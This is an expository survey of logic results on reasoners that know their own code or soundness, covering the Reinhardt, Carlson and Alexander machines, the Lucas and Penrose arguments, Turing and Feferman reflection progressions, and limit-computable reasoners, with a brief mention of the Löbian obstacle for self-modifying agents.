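In 1985, William Reinhardt proved that this ignorance is unavoidable for a machine that knows its own factivity. A machine's code is its number in some fixed list of all programs. Suppose a machine knows its own code, and so knows which program lists its knowledge. It can then work out the number e of a program that lists exactly those numbers n for which the machine knows "program n never lists n". It can reason as follows:

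1. For every n, program e lists n if and only if I know that program n never lists n.
2. So program e lists e if and only if I know that program e never lists e.
3. If program e lists e, then I know that it never does, and since whatever I know is true, it never does.
4. So program e never lists e.

The machine knows everything it used in this argument, so it knows line 4. By line 2, program e then lists e, which contradicts line 4. Therefore, no machine can both satisfy the axioms of epistemic arithmetic and know its own code.

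A machine that knows its own code can translate "I know A" into the arithmetical statement "this program lists the code of A". The diagonal lemma applies to arithmetical statements, so it allows the kind of self-reference that putting K in front of formulas was supposed to prevent.

Line 3 requires the machine to know that its knowledge is factive. If its knowledge is factive but the machine doesn't know this, outsiders can still use the argument to show that program e never lists e. The machine can't reach that conclusion, so there is no contradiction.

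### Knowing that one is some machine

"I know that there is a program that lists my knowledge" is a weaker claim than "there is a program that I know lists my knowledge", just as a detective may know that somebody on the train committed a murder without knowing who did it. Reinhardt refuted the stronger claim for reasoners that know their own factivity, but conjectured that the weaker one was consistent with the axioms of epistemic arithmetic. Timothy Carlson proved this conjecture in 2000, in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis*.

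It is easy to construct a reasoner that knows it is some machine, if we require nothing else of it. Alexander (2020) shows in *Self-referential theories* that we can add this claim to a wide range of theories without making them false. The claim is true of a theory if some program lists the theory's theorems. Adding the claim as an axiom leaves the theorems listable, so the claim stays true.

Factivity lacks this property. "Whatever I know is true" is true only if all the machine's other axioms are true, and the machine's knowledge also includes the factivity axioms. To deal with this circularity, Carlson used deep theorems about the structure of the ordinals, numbers that extend counting beyond the finite.

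Carlson's machine also knows that it is consistent, because it knows that if it knew 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 would be true, and it knows that 0 = 1 is false. This is compatible with Gödel's second theorem, which is about the arithmetical sentence "program c never lists 0 = 1", where c is the machine's actual code. The machine knows ¬K(0 = 1), which describes the same fact, but it doesn't know the arithmetical sentence because it can't tell that program c is itself. As with Feferman's description of PA's axioms, what a reasoner can establish about itself depends on how it describes itself.

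### Alexander's machine

Conversely, Alexander's machine knows its own code but not its own factivity, although everything it knows is true.

To build it, Alexander starts with a separate theory Σ(n) for each number n. All these theories contain PA and the axiom groups K1, K2 and K4. Each Σ(n) also contains, for every formula A(x), the axiom

for every x, KA(x) if and only if program n lists the pair (x, the code of A).

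Together, these axioms amount to "I am program n". The theory also includes some further truths of logic with numerals filled in, and every axiom again with any number of K's in front. It leaves out factivity (K3).

For most values of n, the theory is wrong about itself. If program n lists nothing, for example, then Σ(n) implies ¬K(0 = 0), because the pair for 0 = 0 is not on the list. But K1 gives K(0 = 0), so the theory is inconsistent.

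The next step is to find an n for which the description is correct. Given any n, we can write a program that lists all the pairs (m, the code of A) such that A(m) follows from Σ(n). Call the number of this program f(n). The description in Σ(n) refers to program n, but program f(n) is the one that lists what follows from Σ(n). A program can compute f(n) from n, so Kleene's recursion theorem provides an n for which programs n and f(n) list exactly the same pairs. The description in Σ(n) is correct for this n.

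Alexander then interprets KA as "A follows from Σ(n)" and checks that every axiom is true:

- PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers.
- K1 and K2 are true because a theory's consequences include the truths of logic and are closed under deduction.
- K4 is true because if A follows from certain axioms, those axioms with a K in front are also axioms, and KA follows from them by K1 and K2.
- "I am program n" is true by the choice of n.

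Since all the axioms are true, everything that follows from them is true as well. The machine's knowledge is therefore factive.

Although we have shown that K3 is true, we cannot add it to the axioms and repeat the argument. The recursion theorem would still give a suitable n for the larger theory, but to check K3 there, we would need to know that all the theory's consequences are true, and these include K3 itself. Reinhardt's theorem shows that no other check could succeed, because the new machine would know both its code and its factivity.

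The machine can translate K into arithmetic, so it can carry out Löb's proof with K in place of □. It therefore knows the factivity statement KA → A only for sentences A that it already knows, which makes it modest in Smullyan's sense. In particular, it doesn't know that it is consistent.

| | Knows it has a code | Knows which code | Knows its own factivity | Knows it is consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
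| Carlson's machine | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Alexander's machine | yes | yes | no | no |

### Gödel's disjunction

These machines bear on a claim about human mathematicians that Gödel made in his 1951 lecture. He considered all the statements that an idealised human mind could prove by any correct method, which later authors call absolutely provable. Gödel's disjunction is the claim that either no machine can produce exactly these statements, or there are mathematical problems that the human mind can never solve, or both.

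The disjunction follows from the four-way theorem. Suppose some program lists exactly the absolutely provable statements of arithmetic. These statements then have a theoremhood predicate in the language of arithmetic, and they are all true because correct proofs establish only truths. So they can't be complete, and there is an arithmetical statement that humans can neither prove nor refute.

Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". Reinhardt later proved a formal version in a system Koellner calls EAT, which adds a truth predicate to epistemic arithmetic. The predicate applies only to sentences that don't contain it.

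Gödel thought that either alternative would count against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, it seems to surpass the brain, which looks like a machine with finitely many parts. If some problems are unsolvable, he argued, then mathematics can't be our own creation, because creators know all the properties of what they create. This second argument is weak, because people often write programs without gaining any way to find out whether those programs halt.

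Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines and that it can solve every mathematical problem, though he didn't claim to have proved either. The second claim is much stronger. If it is true, the absolutely provable statements of arithmetic are exactly the true ones, and no arithmetical formula defines the set of true statements. The mind would then surpass not only ordinary machines but every reasoner whose set of theorems can be defined by an arithmetical formula.

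Gödel's argument about lists of axioms left open whether some computer is equivalent to human mathematical intuition. According to Hao Wang's notes of their conversations, which Koellner quotes, Gödel thought this unlikely, but said that if there is such a computer, either we don't know its exact specification or we don't know that it works correctly. Carlson's machine is an example of the first possibility, and Alexander's of the second.

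### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, claimed that Gödel's theorem rules out machines as models of the mind. Any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. But we can see that the sentence is true, he argued, so the machine is not a complete model of our minds.

We can see only that if the machine is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true. A machine as strong as PA can prove this conditional too. Lucas also needs to know that the machine is consistent, which can be hard. Koellner's example is PA with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom. The hypothesis is unproved and equivalent to a Pi-1 sentence. If it is false, PA can refute it by calculation, so the extended theory is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. Lucas would therefore have to settle the Riemann hypothesis to know that this machine is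 consistent.

Lucas might reply that an idealised mathematician could tell whether the machine is consistent, but that would assume what he wants to prove. A mathematician who could do this for every machine could use the same ability to settle every Pi-1 sentence, which no machine can do.

In *Satan stultified*, his reply to Benacerraf, Lucas (1968) described the argument as "a schema of disproof". The mechanist must first name a machine, and Lucas then shows that it is not his mind. He added that if mechanists say only that we are some unknown kind of machine, their claim has no content.

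This creates some difficulty for mechanists who claim to have found the right machine, but it doesn't refute them. If a mechanist convinces Lucas that he is a certain consistent program, Lucas can use this outside information to deduce that program's Gödel sentence. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that this is no contradiction, because the program was only supposed to capture what Lucas could work out on his own.

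The charge of emptiness fails too. Shapiro notes that I could have very good inductive evidence that I am a particular machine, even though I could never prove it with mathematical certainty. A study of my brain might supply such evidence. Koellner uses Carlson's theorem to show that "I know that I am some machine" is consistent with all the axioms of EAT. These axioms seem to include everything Lucas assumes about knowledge and truth, so no argument from those assumptions alone can show that the mind is not a machine.

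### Penrose's two arguments

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose tried to supply the premise that Lucas lacked. He argued that if a formal system captured all our mathematical reasoning, we could examine its axioms and rules and see that each was correct. Chalmers objects that a program that simulates a brain need not have recognisable axioms and rules. Craig's method can always produce a set of axioms, but these may be no easier to assess than the program.

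Penrose's second argument avoids this problem, and Chalmers considers it much more interesting. Penrose (1996) complained that almost none of the nine commentators on his book had addressed it. Let "I am F" mean that the formal system F captures exactly the mathematical statements I could ever establish, and let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. The argument goes as follows:

1. If I am F, then F is sound, because I can establish only truths.
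2. If I am F, then F′ is sound too, because its extra axiom is true.
3. So if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ doesn't prove it.
4. I have just established the conditional "if I am F, then the Gödel sentence of F′ is true". So if I am F, then F proves this conditional.
5. F′ contains F and the axiom "I am F", so F′ proves its own Gödel sentence. This contradicts step 3, so I am not F.

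Since F could be any formal system, it would follow that I am not a machine. I only suppose that I am F and derive a contradiction. I don't need to know that I am F, or to inspect F and see that it is sound.

Chalmers, following a suggestion of McCullough's, replied that the contradiction arises even without the assumption that we are machines. If a reasoner can refer to its own beliefs by their codes, meets the three derivability conditions and is certain that it is consistent, then the derivation of Gödel's second theorem shows that it is inconsistent. This derivation doesn't assume that a program can list the reasoner's beliefs, so the result also applies to a noncomputable reasoner. Chalmers concluded that Penrose should give up the assumption that we know we are sound, not the assumption that we are machines.

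This claim doesn't hold for all reasoners. Carlson's machine knows its own factivity without contradiction, because it can't refer to its knowledge by codes in the way that Chalmers's derivation requires. But this gives little support to Penrose's view that human reasoners aren't machines, because Carlson's reasoner is itself a machine.

Penrose answered by limiting the claims to sentences of the form "this Turing machine never halts", which are the Pi-1 sentences. He imagined a reasoner B that uses an oracle to assert exactly the true ones. B may privately believe that it is always right, but it never asserts this. The diagonal sentence "B does not assert this sentence" is not a Pi-1 sentence, so B could not assert it either, and no contradiction arises.

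B is consistent, but the restriction also removes a step Penrose needs. In step 4, F must prove a conditional that begins with "I am F". This conditional is about everything the reasoner could establish, so it is not a statement that some machine never halts. Stern notes that restricting the principles even to arithmetical sentences, a much larger class, would invalidate both the move from step 1 to step 2 and the move to step 4.

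Penrose assumes that whatever the reasoner knows is true, and that the reasoner knows whatever he proves in the course of the argument. If knowledge is an unrestricted predicate of sentences, these assumptions are inconsistent, as the knower paradox shows. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, Shapiro similarly finds that the argument seems to require unrestricted predicates for truth and knowability, which make its premises inconsistent. He also finds that the usual restrictions either invalidate the reasoning or need assumptions that a mechanist can reject.

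According to Wang, Gödel had hoped that a solution to such paradoxes would lead to a proof that the mind is not a machine. Koellner tested this hope in a second paper, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018). It presents a consistent system, DTK, in which truth and absolute provability can apply to sentences that mention them. DTK proves Gödel's disjunction, but Penrose's argument is invalid there, and the system neither proves nor refutes either of the disjunction's two alternatives. Koellner also shows that stronger principles about absolute provability don't change this, and gives reasons to think that other plausible theories of truth wouldn't help.

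Stern found theories of truth in which one can prove that the mind is not a machine, but the proof gives Penrose little support. Let L be the liar sentence, "L is not true". Every formal system based on classical logic proves "L or not L". In Stern's theories, "L or not L" doesn't count as true, because neither L nor "not L" does. Only truths are absolutely provable, so absolute provability can't coincide with what any of these formal systems proves. The mind differs from the machines because it proves less than they do. Stern considers the argument unconvincing because it exploits a pathological feature of these theories.

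### Will the "no" light flash?

A thought experiment by McCullough shows how certainty of one's own soundness can lead to error even without a formal system. In his earlier experiment with two buttons, the subject could privately know that the answer was "no" even though he couldn't truthfully push the button. The second version removes this possibility by using probes in the subject's brain to detect his beliefs directly. A light marked "yes" flashes if he believes that the answer to a question is "yes", and a light marked "no" flashes if he believes that it is "no". The experimenter asks him, "Will the 'no' light flash?"

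| Subject's belief | Light that flashes | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | "yes" | no |
| "no" | "no" | yes |
| neither | neither | no |

The subject is wrong if he believes either answer, so he can avoid error only by believing neither. If his beliefs are sound, the correct answer is therefore "no", which the experimenter can know but the subject can't.

Suppose the subject is certain that his beliefs are sound. He works through the table and rules out the first two rows, because in both he would be mistaken. He concludes that no light will flash, and that the answer is therefore "no". The probes detect this belief and the "no" light flashes, so he is wrong. His beliefs may have been sound before, but reasoning from the assumption that they were sound led him to a false one.

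The subject also assumed that the lights correctly report his beliefs. If he doubts this, he can't rule out any rows by thinking about his own soundness, and he can keep believing that he is sound. Knowing how the lights respond to his beliefs is a small part of what a machine knows when it knows its own code. Carlson's machine is certain of its factivity, so it can't also be certain that such a light reports its knowledge. Alexander's machine can be certain about the light, but it then has to leave open whether its own answer would be right.

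The subject of the experiment can't be completely certain about both himself and the lights. He can still be certain about limited topics, such as sums of small numbers, and he can safely accept that if he is sound, the "no" light won't flash. The experiment doesn't show that any of his actual beliefs are false.

Penrose holds that it would be unreasonable for mathematicians to doubt the basis of their most secure beliefs. McCullough replies that this shows only that nobody could ever convince Penrose that his reasoning is computable, not that it is noncomputable. Carlson's later theorem suggests that even this is too strong, because a reasoner that is certain of its own soundness can accept that it is some program, as long as it never becomes certain which one.

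## Reasoners that repeatedly add trust in their own axioms

PA can't prove its own consistency, but anyone who accepts PA's axioms as true also accepts that PA is consistent and can add this as a new axiom. The larger theory can't prove its own consistency either, and there is just as much reason to add that theory's consistency as another axiom.

### The first stages

We write Con(T) for the sentence that expresses the consistency of T. The process begins like this:

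- T(0) is PA.
- T(1) is T(0) with the axiom Con(T(0)).
- T(2) is T(1) with the axiom Con(T(1)), and so on for every finite number.
- T(ω) contains the axioms of all these theories. Here ω is the first infinite ordinal.
- T(ω + 1) is T(ω) with the axiom Con(T(ω)).

T(ω) proves that each finite stage is consistent, but doesn't prove its own consistency. Such a proof would use only finitely many axioms, so some T(n) would contain them all. That T(n) would then prove that T(ω) is consistent, and therefore that T(n) itself is, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent theory of this kind. T(ω + 1) is therefore stronger than T(ω), and the process continues through ω + 2, ω + ω, ω² and beyond. Turing's *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939) opens with a sequence of this kind.

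Instead of consistency, each step can add a stronger reflection principle:

| Principle for a theory T | New axioms |
|---|---|
| Consistency | T does not prove 0 = 1 |
| Local reflection | if T proves A, then A (one axiom for each sentence A) |
| Uniform reflection | for every x, if T proves A(x), then A(x) (one axiom for each formula A) |

Local reflection includes consistency as the case where A is "0 = 1". Uniform reflection goes further because a single axiom covers infinitely many sentences. For example, uniform reflection for PA allows the inference from "for every n, PA proves that its n-th finite fragment is consistent" to "every fragment is consistent", which PA alone cannot make.

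### Names for infinite stages

Con(T(ω)) has to be a sentence of arithmetic, so it must contain a description of T(ω)'s axioms. A computable reasoner also needs a program that lists those axioms. Programs work with numbers and strings, not with infinite ordinals, so the reasoner needs a number to serve as the name, or notation, of each stage. Alexander uses a version of Kleene's system of names:

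- 0 names the ordinal 0.
- If a names an ordinal, 2^a names the next one.
- If program e outputs a name for every input 0, 1, 2 and so on, then 3·5^e names the smallest ordinal that is at least as large as all the ordinals named.

The ordinals from 0 to 4 therefore have the names 0, 1, 2, 4 and 16. In Kleene's own version, the ordinals named by program e must also keep increasing, so each finite ordinal has only one name. But ω has infinitely many, because infinitely many programs list names of larger and larger finite ordinals.

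A name also gives instructions for listing axioms. For 2^a, the reasoner lists the axioms at a and adds the new axiom about them. For 3·5^e, it runs program e and combines the axioms at all the names that e outputs. Turing called such a system an ordinal logic. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) defines an ordinal logic as any uniform, effective way of assigning a formal system to each effective representation of an ordinal.

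Two names for the same ordinal can lead to different theories. The consistency axiom at 2^(3·5^e) mentions program e, and PA may be unable to prove that e has the same outputs as some simpler program.

### Turing's completeness theorem

Turing proved that for every true Pi-1 sentence, there is a name for ω + 1 at which the theory proves that sentence. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is the sentence "for every n, 2n + 4 is the sum of two primes", and a program can check each case. To find the name, we write a program e that does the following on input n:

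1. Check the cases from 0 to n.
2. If they all hold, output the name of the finite ordinal n.
3. If one fails, output 2^a, where a is 3·5^e.

The recursion theorem lets program e use its own number in its last line. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program never reaches that line and outputs the names of 0, 1, 2 and so on, so a names ω and 2^a names ω + 1.

The theory at 2^a has an axiom stating that the theory at a is consistent, so it can prove the conjecture by contradiction. Suppose the conjecture is false. Program e then outputs 2^a at some point, so the theory at a contains every axiom of the theory at 2^a, including this consistency axiom. The theory at a therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. This contradicts the axiom, so the conjecture is true.

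We learn nothing about primes from the proof, because we could write the same kind of program for any Pi-1 sentence, even a false one. If the sentence is false, a isn't a correct name and the theory at 2^a is inconsistent. To trust the theory at 2^a, we first need to know that a names ω, which is true only if the conjecture is true. No single name works for every true Pi-1 sentence, because any sound theory whose axioms a program can list fails to prove some of these sentences.

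If the conjecture is true, the theory at a has the same axioms as an ordinary T(ω), but a different description of them. Feferman's description of PA's axioms made a consistency statement easier to prove, while with Turing's description the resulting consistency statement is strong enough to imply the conjecture.

In *Re: Progressions of theories*, a message to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, Franzén (2003) attributed completeness theorems like this one to "convoluted non-standard definitions" of the axioms. Zach (2003) replied that the formula defining the axioms looked perfectly natural to him, and that the tricky part was surely the codes for the ordinals. These views are compatible, because the rule that turns a code into a list of axioms is natural but produces a strange description of the axioms when the code is strange.

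### Feferman's completeness theorem

Turing conjectured that repeated local reflection would eventually prove every true sentence of arithmetic. Feferman showed that it doesn't.

Each instance of local reflection has the form "if T proves A, then A". If T doesn't prove A, then "T does not prove A" is a true Pi-1 sentence that implies the instance. If T does prove A, then A is a theorem of T and implies the instance. Either way, the new axiom follows from T and the true Pi-1 sentences. Everything provable at a correct name therefore follows from PA and all true Pi-1 sentences. By Salehi and Seraji's generalisation of Gödel's theorem, that theory doesn't prove some true Pi-2 sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* likewise uses the arithmetical hierarchy to show that Turing's method can't prove all true Pi-2 sentences.

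In 1962, Feferman proved that repeated uniform reflection reaches every true sentence of arithmetic. If a theory can prove that an earlier stage proves each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, uniform reflection for that stage gives "for every x, A(x)". According to *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021), Feferman used this to imitate the omega-rule along a carefully chosen name.

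His proof is notoriously difficult. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives a much simpler one that uses orders instead of names. A computable linear order arranges numbers in a line so that a program can decide which of any two comes first. It is a well-order if it contains no endless descending sequence, and the ordinals measure the lengths of well-orders. The simpler proof has three steps.

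The first step is to construct, for any arithmetical sentence, a computable order L that is a well-order exactly when the sentence is true. The finite attempts to build a refutation of the sentence piece by piece form a tree, in which each attempt branches into its possible continuations. Some branch goes on for ever exactly when the sentence is false. L arranges the attempts in a line, with each one after all its continuations, so an endless branch becomes an endless descending sequence.

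Next, Pakhomov and his co-authors show that PA with induction along L proves the sentence. Induction along L is the principle that if a property holds of each element of L whenever it holds of all earlier elements, then it holds of every element of L.

Finally, they show that uniform reflection repeated along L, with one extra step at the end, proves this form of induction. Suppose the theory at position b proves induction up to c, for each c before b. Uniform reflection combines these results into the single statement that induction holds up to every c before b, which gives induction up to b. Proving that this happens at every position seems to require induction along L, which would be circular. But by Löb's theorem, PA only has to prove the claim on the assumption that PA proves it.

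Pakhomov and colleagues also calculate how many steps are enough:

| True sentences | Length of a suitable order | Ordinal with a suitable Kleene name |
|---|---|---|
| Pi-1 | 2 | ω + 1 |
| Pi-3 | ω + 1 | ω² + 1 |
| Pi-5 | ω² + 1 | ω³ + 1 |
| Pi-(2n + 1) | ω^n + 1 | ω^(n + 1) + 1 |

The lengths for orders can't be reduced. For each n above 0, some true Pi-2n sentence has no proof along any order of length ω^n or less that PA can verify is linear. With Kleene's names, every arithmetical truth has a proof at some ordinal below ω^ω, and no smaller bound covers them all. Feferman's original bound was ω^(ω^(ω + 1)).

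An order with two elements is enough for any true Pi-1 sentence, because the order can be described in a way that depends on whether the sentence is true. A program starts with one element and checks the sentence case by case. If a case fails, the program adds a copy of the rational numbers, which contains endless descending sequences. Either way, it puts one more element at the end. If the sentence is true, the order has only two elements, but PA may be unable to prove this. The construction doesn't work for finite ordinals in Kleene's system, where each has only one name.

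Pakhomov and colleagues regard Feferman's theorem as a negative result because it shows that the number of reflection steps needed to prove a sentence is not a good measure of the sentence's strength. The number is informative only if we restrict ourselves to natural ways of naming ordinals, as logicians do when they use reflection to compare theories.

### Recognising a correct name

A reasoner that applied uniform reflection at all correct names, and only at those, would prove every arithmetical truth. But no program can list exactly the correct names, and no formula of arithmetic can define them. Identifying them is harder than identifying the true sentences of arithmetic. A definition of "correct name" has to quantify over infinite sequences of numbers, because it must rule out endless descending ones.

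The reasoner could instead follow a single path that contains one name for each ordinal that has a name. Feferman proved that the reasoner can prove every arithmetical truth along some of these paths. But *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that finding such a path is harder than identifying the arithmetical truths, and that Feferman stressed that the theorems therefore add little to our knowledge. Feferman and Clifford Spector showed that other paths leave some arithmetical truths unproved. Franzén notes that this incompleteness doesn't depend on the details of how the theories are defined.

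In practice, mathematicians can recognise many names as correct, such as the obvious ones for ω, ω² and ω^ω. Each time, they need an independent reason to believe the name is correct, and the reflection axioms don't provide one.

### Formalising the extension steps

McCullough imagines a mathematician who uses only two rules to accept statements as certain. The first is that the theorems of PA are certain, and the second is that if a theory contains only certain statements, its Gödel sentence is also certain. The mathematician adds Gödel sentences one by one, realises that a program could do this, and combines all the resulting theories into an "Omega theory". He later builds a second Omega theory, a third, and eventually an "Omega-squared theory". Both rules seem obviously safe, so it is hard to see how they could produce a contradiction.

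Each extension requires the mathematician to formalise some of his reasoning and then make what McCullough calls a "leap" to the conclusion that the formalised part is consistent. If he writes a program that makes all these leaps itself, the second rule applies to the program's own theory, so the program proves its own Gödel sentence and is inconsistent. Turing's construction fails in the same way when the original sentence is false, because the theory at a then includes the axiom that it is itself consistent, which should be added only at the next stage.

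McCullough concludes that the mathematician can either leave some of his reasoning unformalised, in which case everything he can prove still forms a theory with a checkable set of axioms, or formalise all of it and become inconsistent. But the first option has this consequence only if he uses a computable method to decide which leaps to make. If he could recognise every correct name and used uniform reflection, no program could list everything he proves. McCullough's argument doesn't rule out such a mathematician, but Feferman's theorem gives no reason to think that any human is one.

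### Trusting other reasoners

In the sequence of extensions, each theory trusts only earlier ones. In *Self-referential theories*, Alexander studies infinitely many machines that refer to one another, ranked by a partial order. A program can list which machines are below which, and the order is well-founded, meaning that no sequence of machines descends for ever. Alexander constructs two families in which everything the machines know is true:

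| | Codes each machine knows | Machines it knows to be factive |
|---|---|---|
| First family | those of all machines, including itself | all machines below it |
| Second family | those of all machines below it | itself and all machines below it |

In the second family, each machine can also know that every machine has some code. If there is only one machine, the first family becomes Alexander's machine that knows its own code, and the second becomes Carlson's machine.

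For the first family, Alexander uses the recursion theorem as he did for the single machine, then works up the order to show that the machines' knowledge is true. If all the machines below a given machine know only truths, the given machine is right to trust them. This covers every machine because the order is well-founded. If any machines were wrong, one of them would have only correct machines below it, and so would be correct too, which is a contradiction. In the second family, each machine also trusts itself, so Alexander extends Carlson's method instead.

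Alexander also shows why a sequence of machines, each trusting the next, usually can't go on for ever. Suppose the machines can recognise some names of ordinals and know the basic rules for forming new ones. A machine's rank is the smallest ordinal above all those whose names it recognises. If machine i knows machine j's code and knows that j is factive, then i can write a program that lists all the names j recognises. Since i also knows that these names are correct, it can use the program to name an ordinal at least as large as all of them, so i has a higher rank than j. An endless sequence of such machines would therefore give an endless descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible.

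The argument also shows that none of these machines can know both its own code and its own factivity, because its rank would then be higher than itself. This gives another proof of Reinhardt's theorem, but only for machines that know the basic rules about names.

If the machines can't talk about names, some orders with endless descending sequences allow families of both kinds. Alexander proves this indirectly, without producing an example. If no such order existed, arithmetic with a truth predicate could define which of these orders are well-founded, but no such definition is possible.

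### Endless chains of consistency proofs

A theory can also trust another in the weaker sense of proving it consistent. Suppose a program lists an endless chain of theories U₀, U₁, U₂, …, all extending PA, and PA proves that each theory proves the consistency of the next. Löb's theorem then implies that all the theories are inconsistent.

Let Z be the sentence "every theory in the chain is inconsistent". If PA proves Z, then so does every theory in the chain, because they all include PA. Each theory then proves that the next one is both consistent and inconsistent, so every theory in the chain is inconsistent. This argument can be formalised in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves Z, then Z". By Löb's theorem, PA proves Z, and since PA is sound, Z is true.

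This argument requires PA to verify the whole chain. Otherwise, the theories can all be consistent. For example, suppose set theory is consistent, and let Uₙ be PA with this false axiom: "Set theory is inconsistent, and if x is the smallest code of a contradiction in it, then x is larger than n and T(x − n) is consistent", where T(x − n) is a stage in the original sequence of consistency axioms.

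For any particular n, Uₙ can prove that x is larger than n + 1. The theory T(x − n) contains the axiom that T(x − n − 1) is consistent, and it can confirm by calculation that x is the smallest code of a contradiction. It therefore proves the new axiom of Uₙ₊₁. Since Uₙ assumes that T(x − n) is consistent, Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent too. The chain counts down from a number that doesn't exist, so it never reaches zero, but PA can't prove this because it can't rule out that x exists. All the theories are still consistent, because they follow from set theory with the added axiom that set theory is inconsistent, and that combined theory is consistent by Gödel's second theorem.

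Sound theories can't form such a chain if each one proves every instance of local reflection for the next, even if PA can't verify that they do. Suppose they did, and let P be the true sentence that describes the chain. By local reflection for "not P", each theory proves that if P is true, the next theory doesn't refute P. So each theory with P added proves that the next one with P added is consistent. PA with P added can verify this chain, so by the earlier argument all the extended theories are inconsistent. But adding a true sentence to a sound theory leaves it sound, so the extended theories are consistent, which is a contradiction. Therefore no program can list the endless descending sequences in Alexander's exceptional families, at least if the machines know PA.

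Agents that modify themselves face a similar problem. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is worthwhile, and the new code may include a new program for finding proofs. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff consider an agent that acts only on what it can prove in some theory and wants to build a successor that relies on proofs in the same theory. To approve the successor without checking each of its future proofs, the agent needs to know that whatever the theory proves about the successor's actions is true, but Löb's theorem prevents the agent from proving this in the theory. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, but the theories then get weaker with each generation. If the agent starts five reflection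 steps above PA and each successor gives up one step, the fifth successor has only PA.

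## Reasoners that may change their minds

The reasoners discussed so far never withdraw a claim they have accepted. A theorem of PA stays a theorem, and a mathematician who adds reflection axioms only extends an existing theory. But mathematicians also withdraw claims when they find mistakes, and a program can do the same. If we count only the claims that such a program eventually accepts and never withdraws, they can form a theory whose theorems no program can list.

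### Assertions and retractions

Savelyev (2022), in *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems*, describes a machine that runs forever and prints sentences, each marked with a plus to assert it or a minus to retract it. The machine's theorems are the sentences it asserts at some point and never retracts afterwards.

For example, a machine can claim, for each polynomial equation, that it has no integer solution, then try integers and retract the claim if it finds a solution. The claims it never retracts are exactly the true ones, which no program can list, by Matiyasevich's theorem. But nobody watching the machine can tell in general whether a claim is final.

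A sentence is a theorem of such a machine if the machine asserts it at some step and doesn't retract it at any later step, which is a Sigma-2 definition. Conversely, a machine of this kind can produce any Sigma-2 set. Suppose x belongs to the set exactly when there is an m such that R(x, m, n) holds for all n, where a program can check R. The machine asserts x and checks R(x, 0, n) for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If a check fails, it retracts x, asserts it again and starts checking with m = 1, then continues in the same way. If x belongs to the set, the machine eventually reaches a suitable m and never retracts x again. Otherwise it keeps retracting x for ever. This argument answers a question from Savelyev's earlier paper, *Incompleteness for stably consistent formal systems* (2020), about whether machines like these can produce every Sigma-2 set.

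In 1965, Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold independently studied a stricter kind of machine, which answers yes-or-no questions and may revise each answer only finitely often. Godziszewski defines the sets such a machine can decide in terms of a computable function g(x, t), which gives the machine's answer about x at time t. For each x, the answers must eventually settle on 1 if x is in the set and on 0 if it isn't. These limit-computable sets are exactly the Delta-2 sets, because both the set and its complement have Sigma-2 definitions.

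Robert Jeroslow applied the idea to theories in *Experimental logics and Δ⁰₂-theories* (1975). An experimental logic uses a checkable relation to specify which justifications it accepts for which sentences at each time. A sentence is recurring if the logic accepts some justification for it at arbitrarily late times, and stable if it accepts the same justification from some time on. Jeroslow took the recurring sentences as theorems. The PhilArchive abstract of a 2012 article by Martin Kaså describes these logics as "rather crude" pictures of axiomatic theories that evolve over time.

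| Behaviour of the reasoner | Its theorems | Level |
|---|---|---|
| never retracts | everything it asserts | Sigma-1 |
| may retract | what it asserts and never retracts afterwards | Sigma-2 |
| may retract | what it accepts again and again for ever | Pi-2 |
| settles on a verdict for every sentence | what it finally accepts | Delta-2 |

One example is what Savelyev calls a speculative reasoner. It starts from PA and provisionally accepts every Pi-1 sentence, retracting the sentence if it finds a counterexample. It bases each conclusion on one derivation at a time. If that derivation loses an axiom, it retracts the conclusion and looks for another derivation. It ends up with all the consequences of PA together with the true Pi-1 sentences. These include the consistency of PA, and Goldbach's conjecture if the conjecture is true. All its theorems are true, but by Salehi and Seraji's generalisation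 of Gödel's theorem, it misses some true Pi-2 sentence.

### A complete theory reached in the limit

A reasoner that may change its mind can also have a complete theory. Let A₀, A₁, A₂, … be a list of all arithmetical sentences. The reasoner searches for contradictions for ever, and at each moment it holds the following views:

1. It accepts A₀ unless it has found a contradiction between A₀ and PA, in which case it accepts ¬A₀.
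2. It treats A₁ in the same way, but looks for contradictions with PA and its current verdict on A₀ together.
3. It continues like this through the list, using all its earlier verdicts each time.

The verdict on A₀ can change only once, from acceptance to rejection. That change may reopen the verdict on A₁, which can then change again. If we write 0 for acceptance and 1 for rejection, the verdicts on the first k sentences form a binary number that can only increase. They therefore change at most 2ᵏ − 1 times, or 1,023 for the first ten sentences. So the reasoner settles on a verdict for every sentence.

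The final theory is complete because the reasoner accepts either A or ¬A for every sentence A. It is also consistent. If a consistent theory contradicts A, it doesn't contradict ¬A, so the reasoner always has an acceptable choice.

The theory is definable in arithmetic, so by the four-way theorem it can't also be sound. For example, if A₀ is "PA is inconsistent", the reasoner accepts this falsehood and never retracts it, because PA can't refute it. If we put "PA is consistent" first instead, the reasoner accepts some other falsehood.

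Jeroslow's 1975 theorem shows what kind of falsehood this must be. As Salehi and Seraji state it, a consistent theory that contains PA and has a Delta-2 set of theorems can't contain all true Pi-1 sentences.

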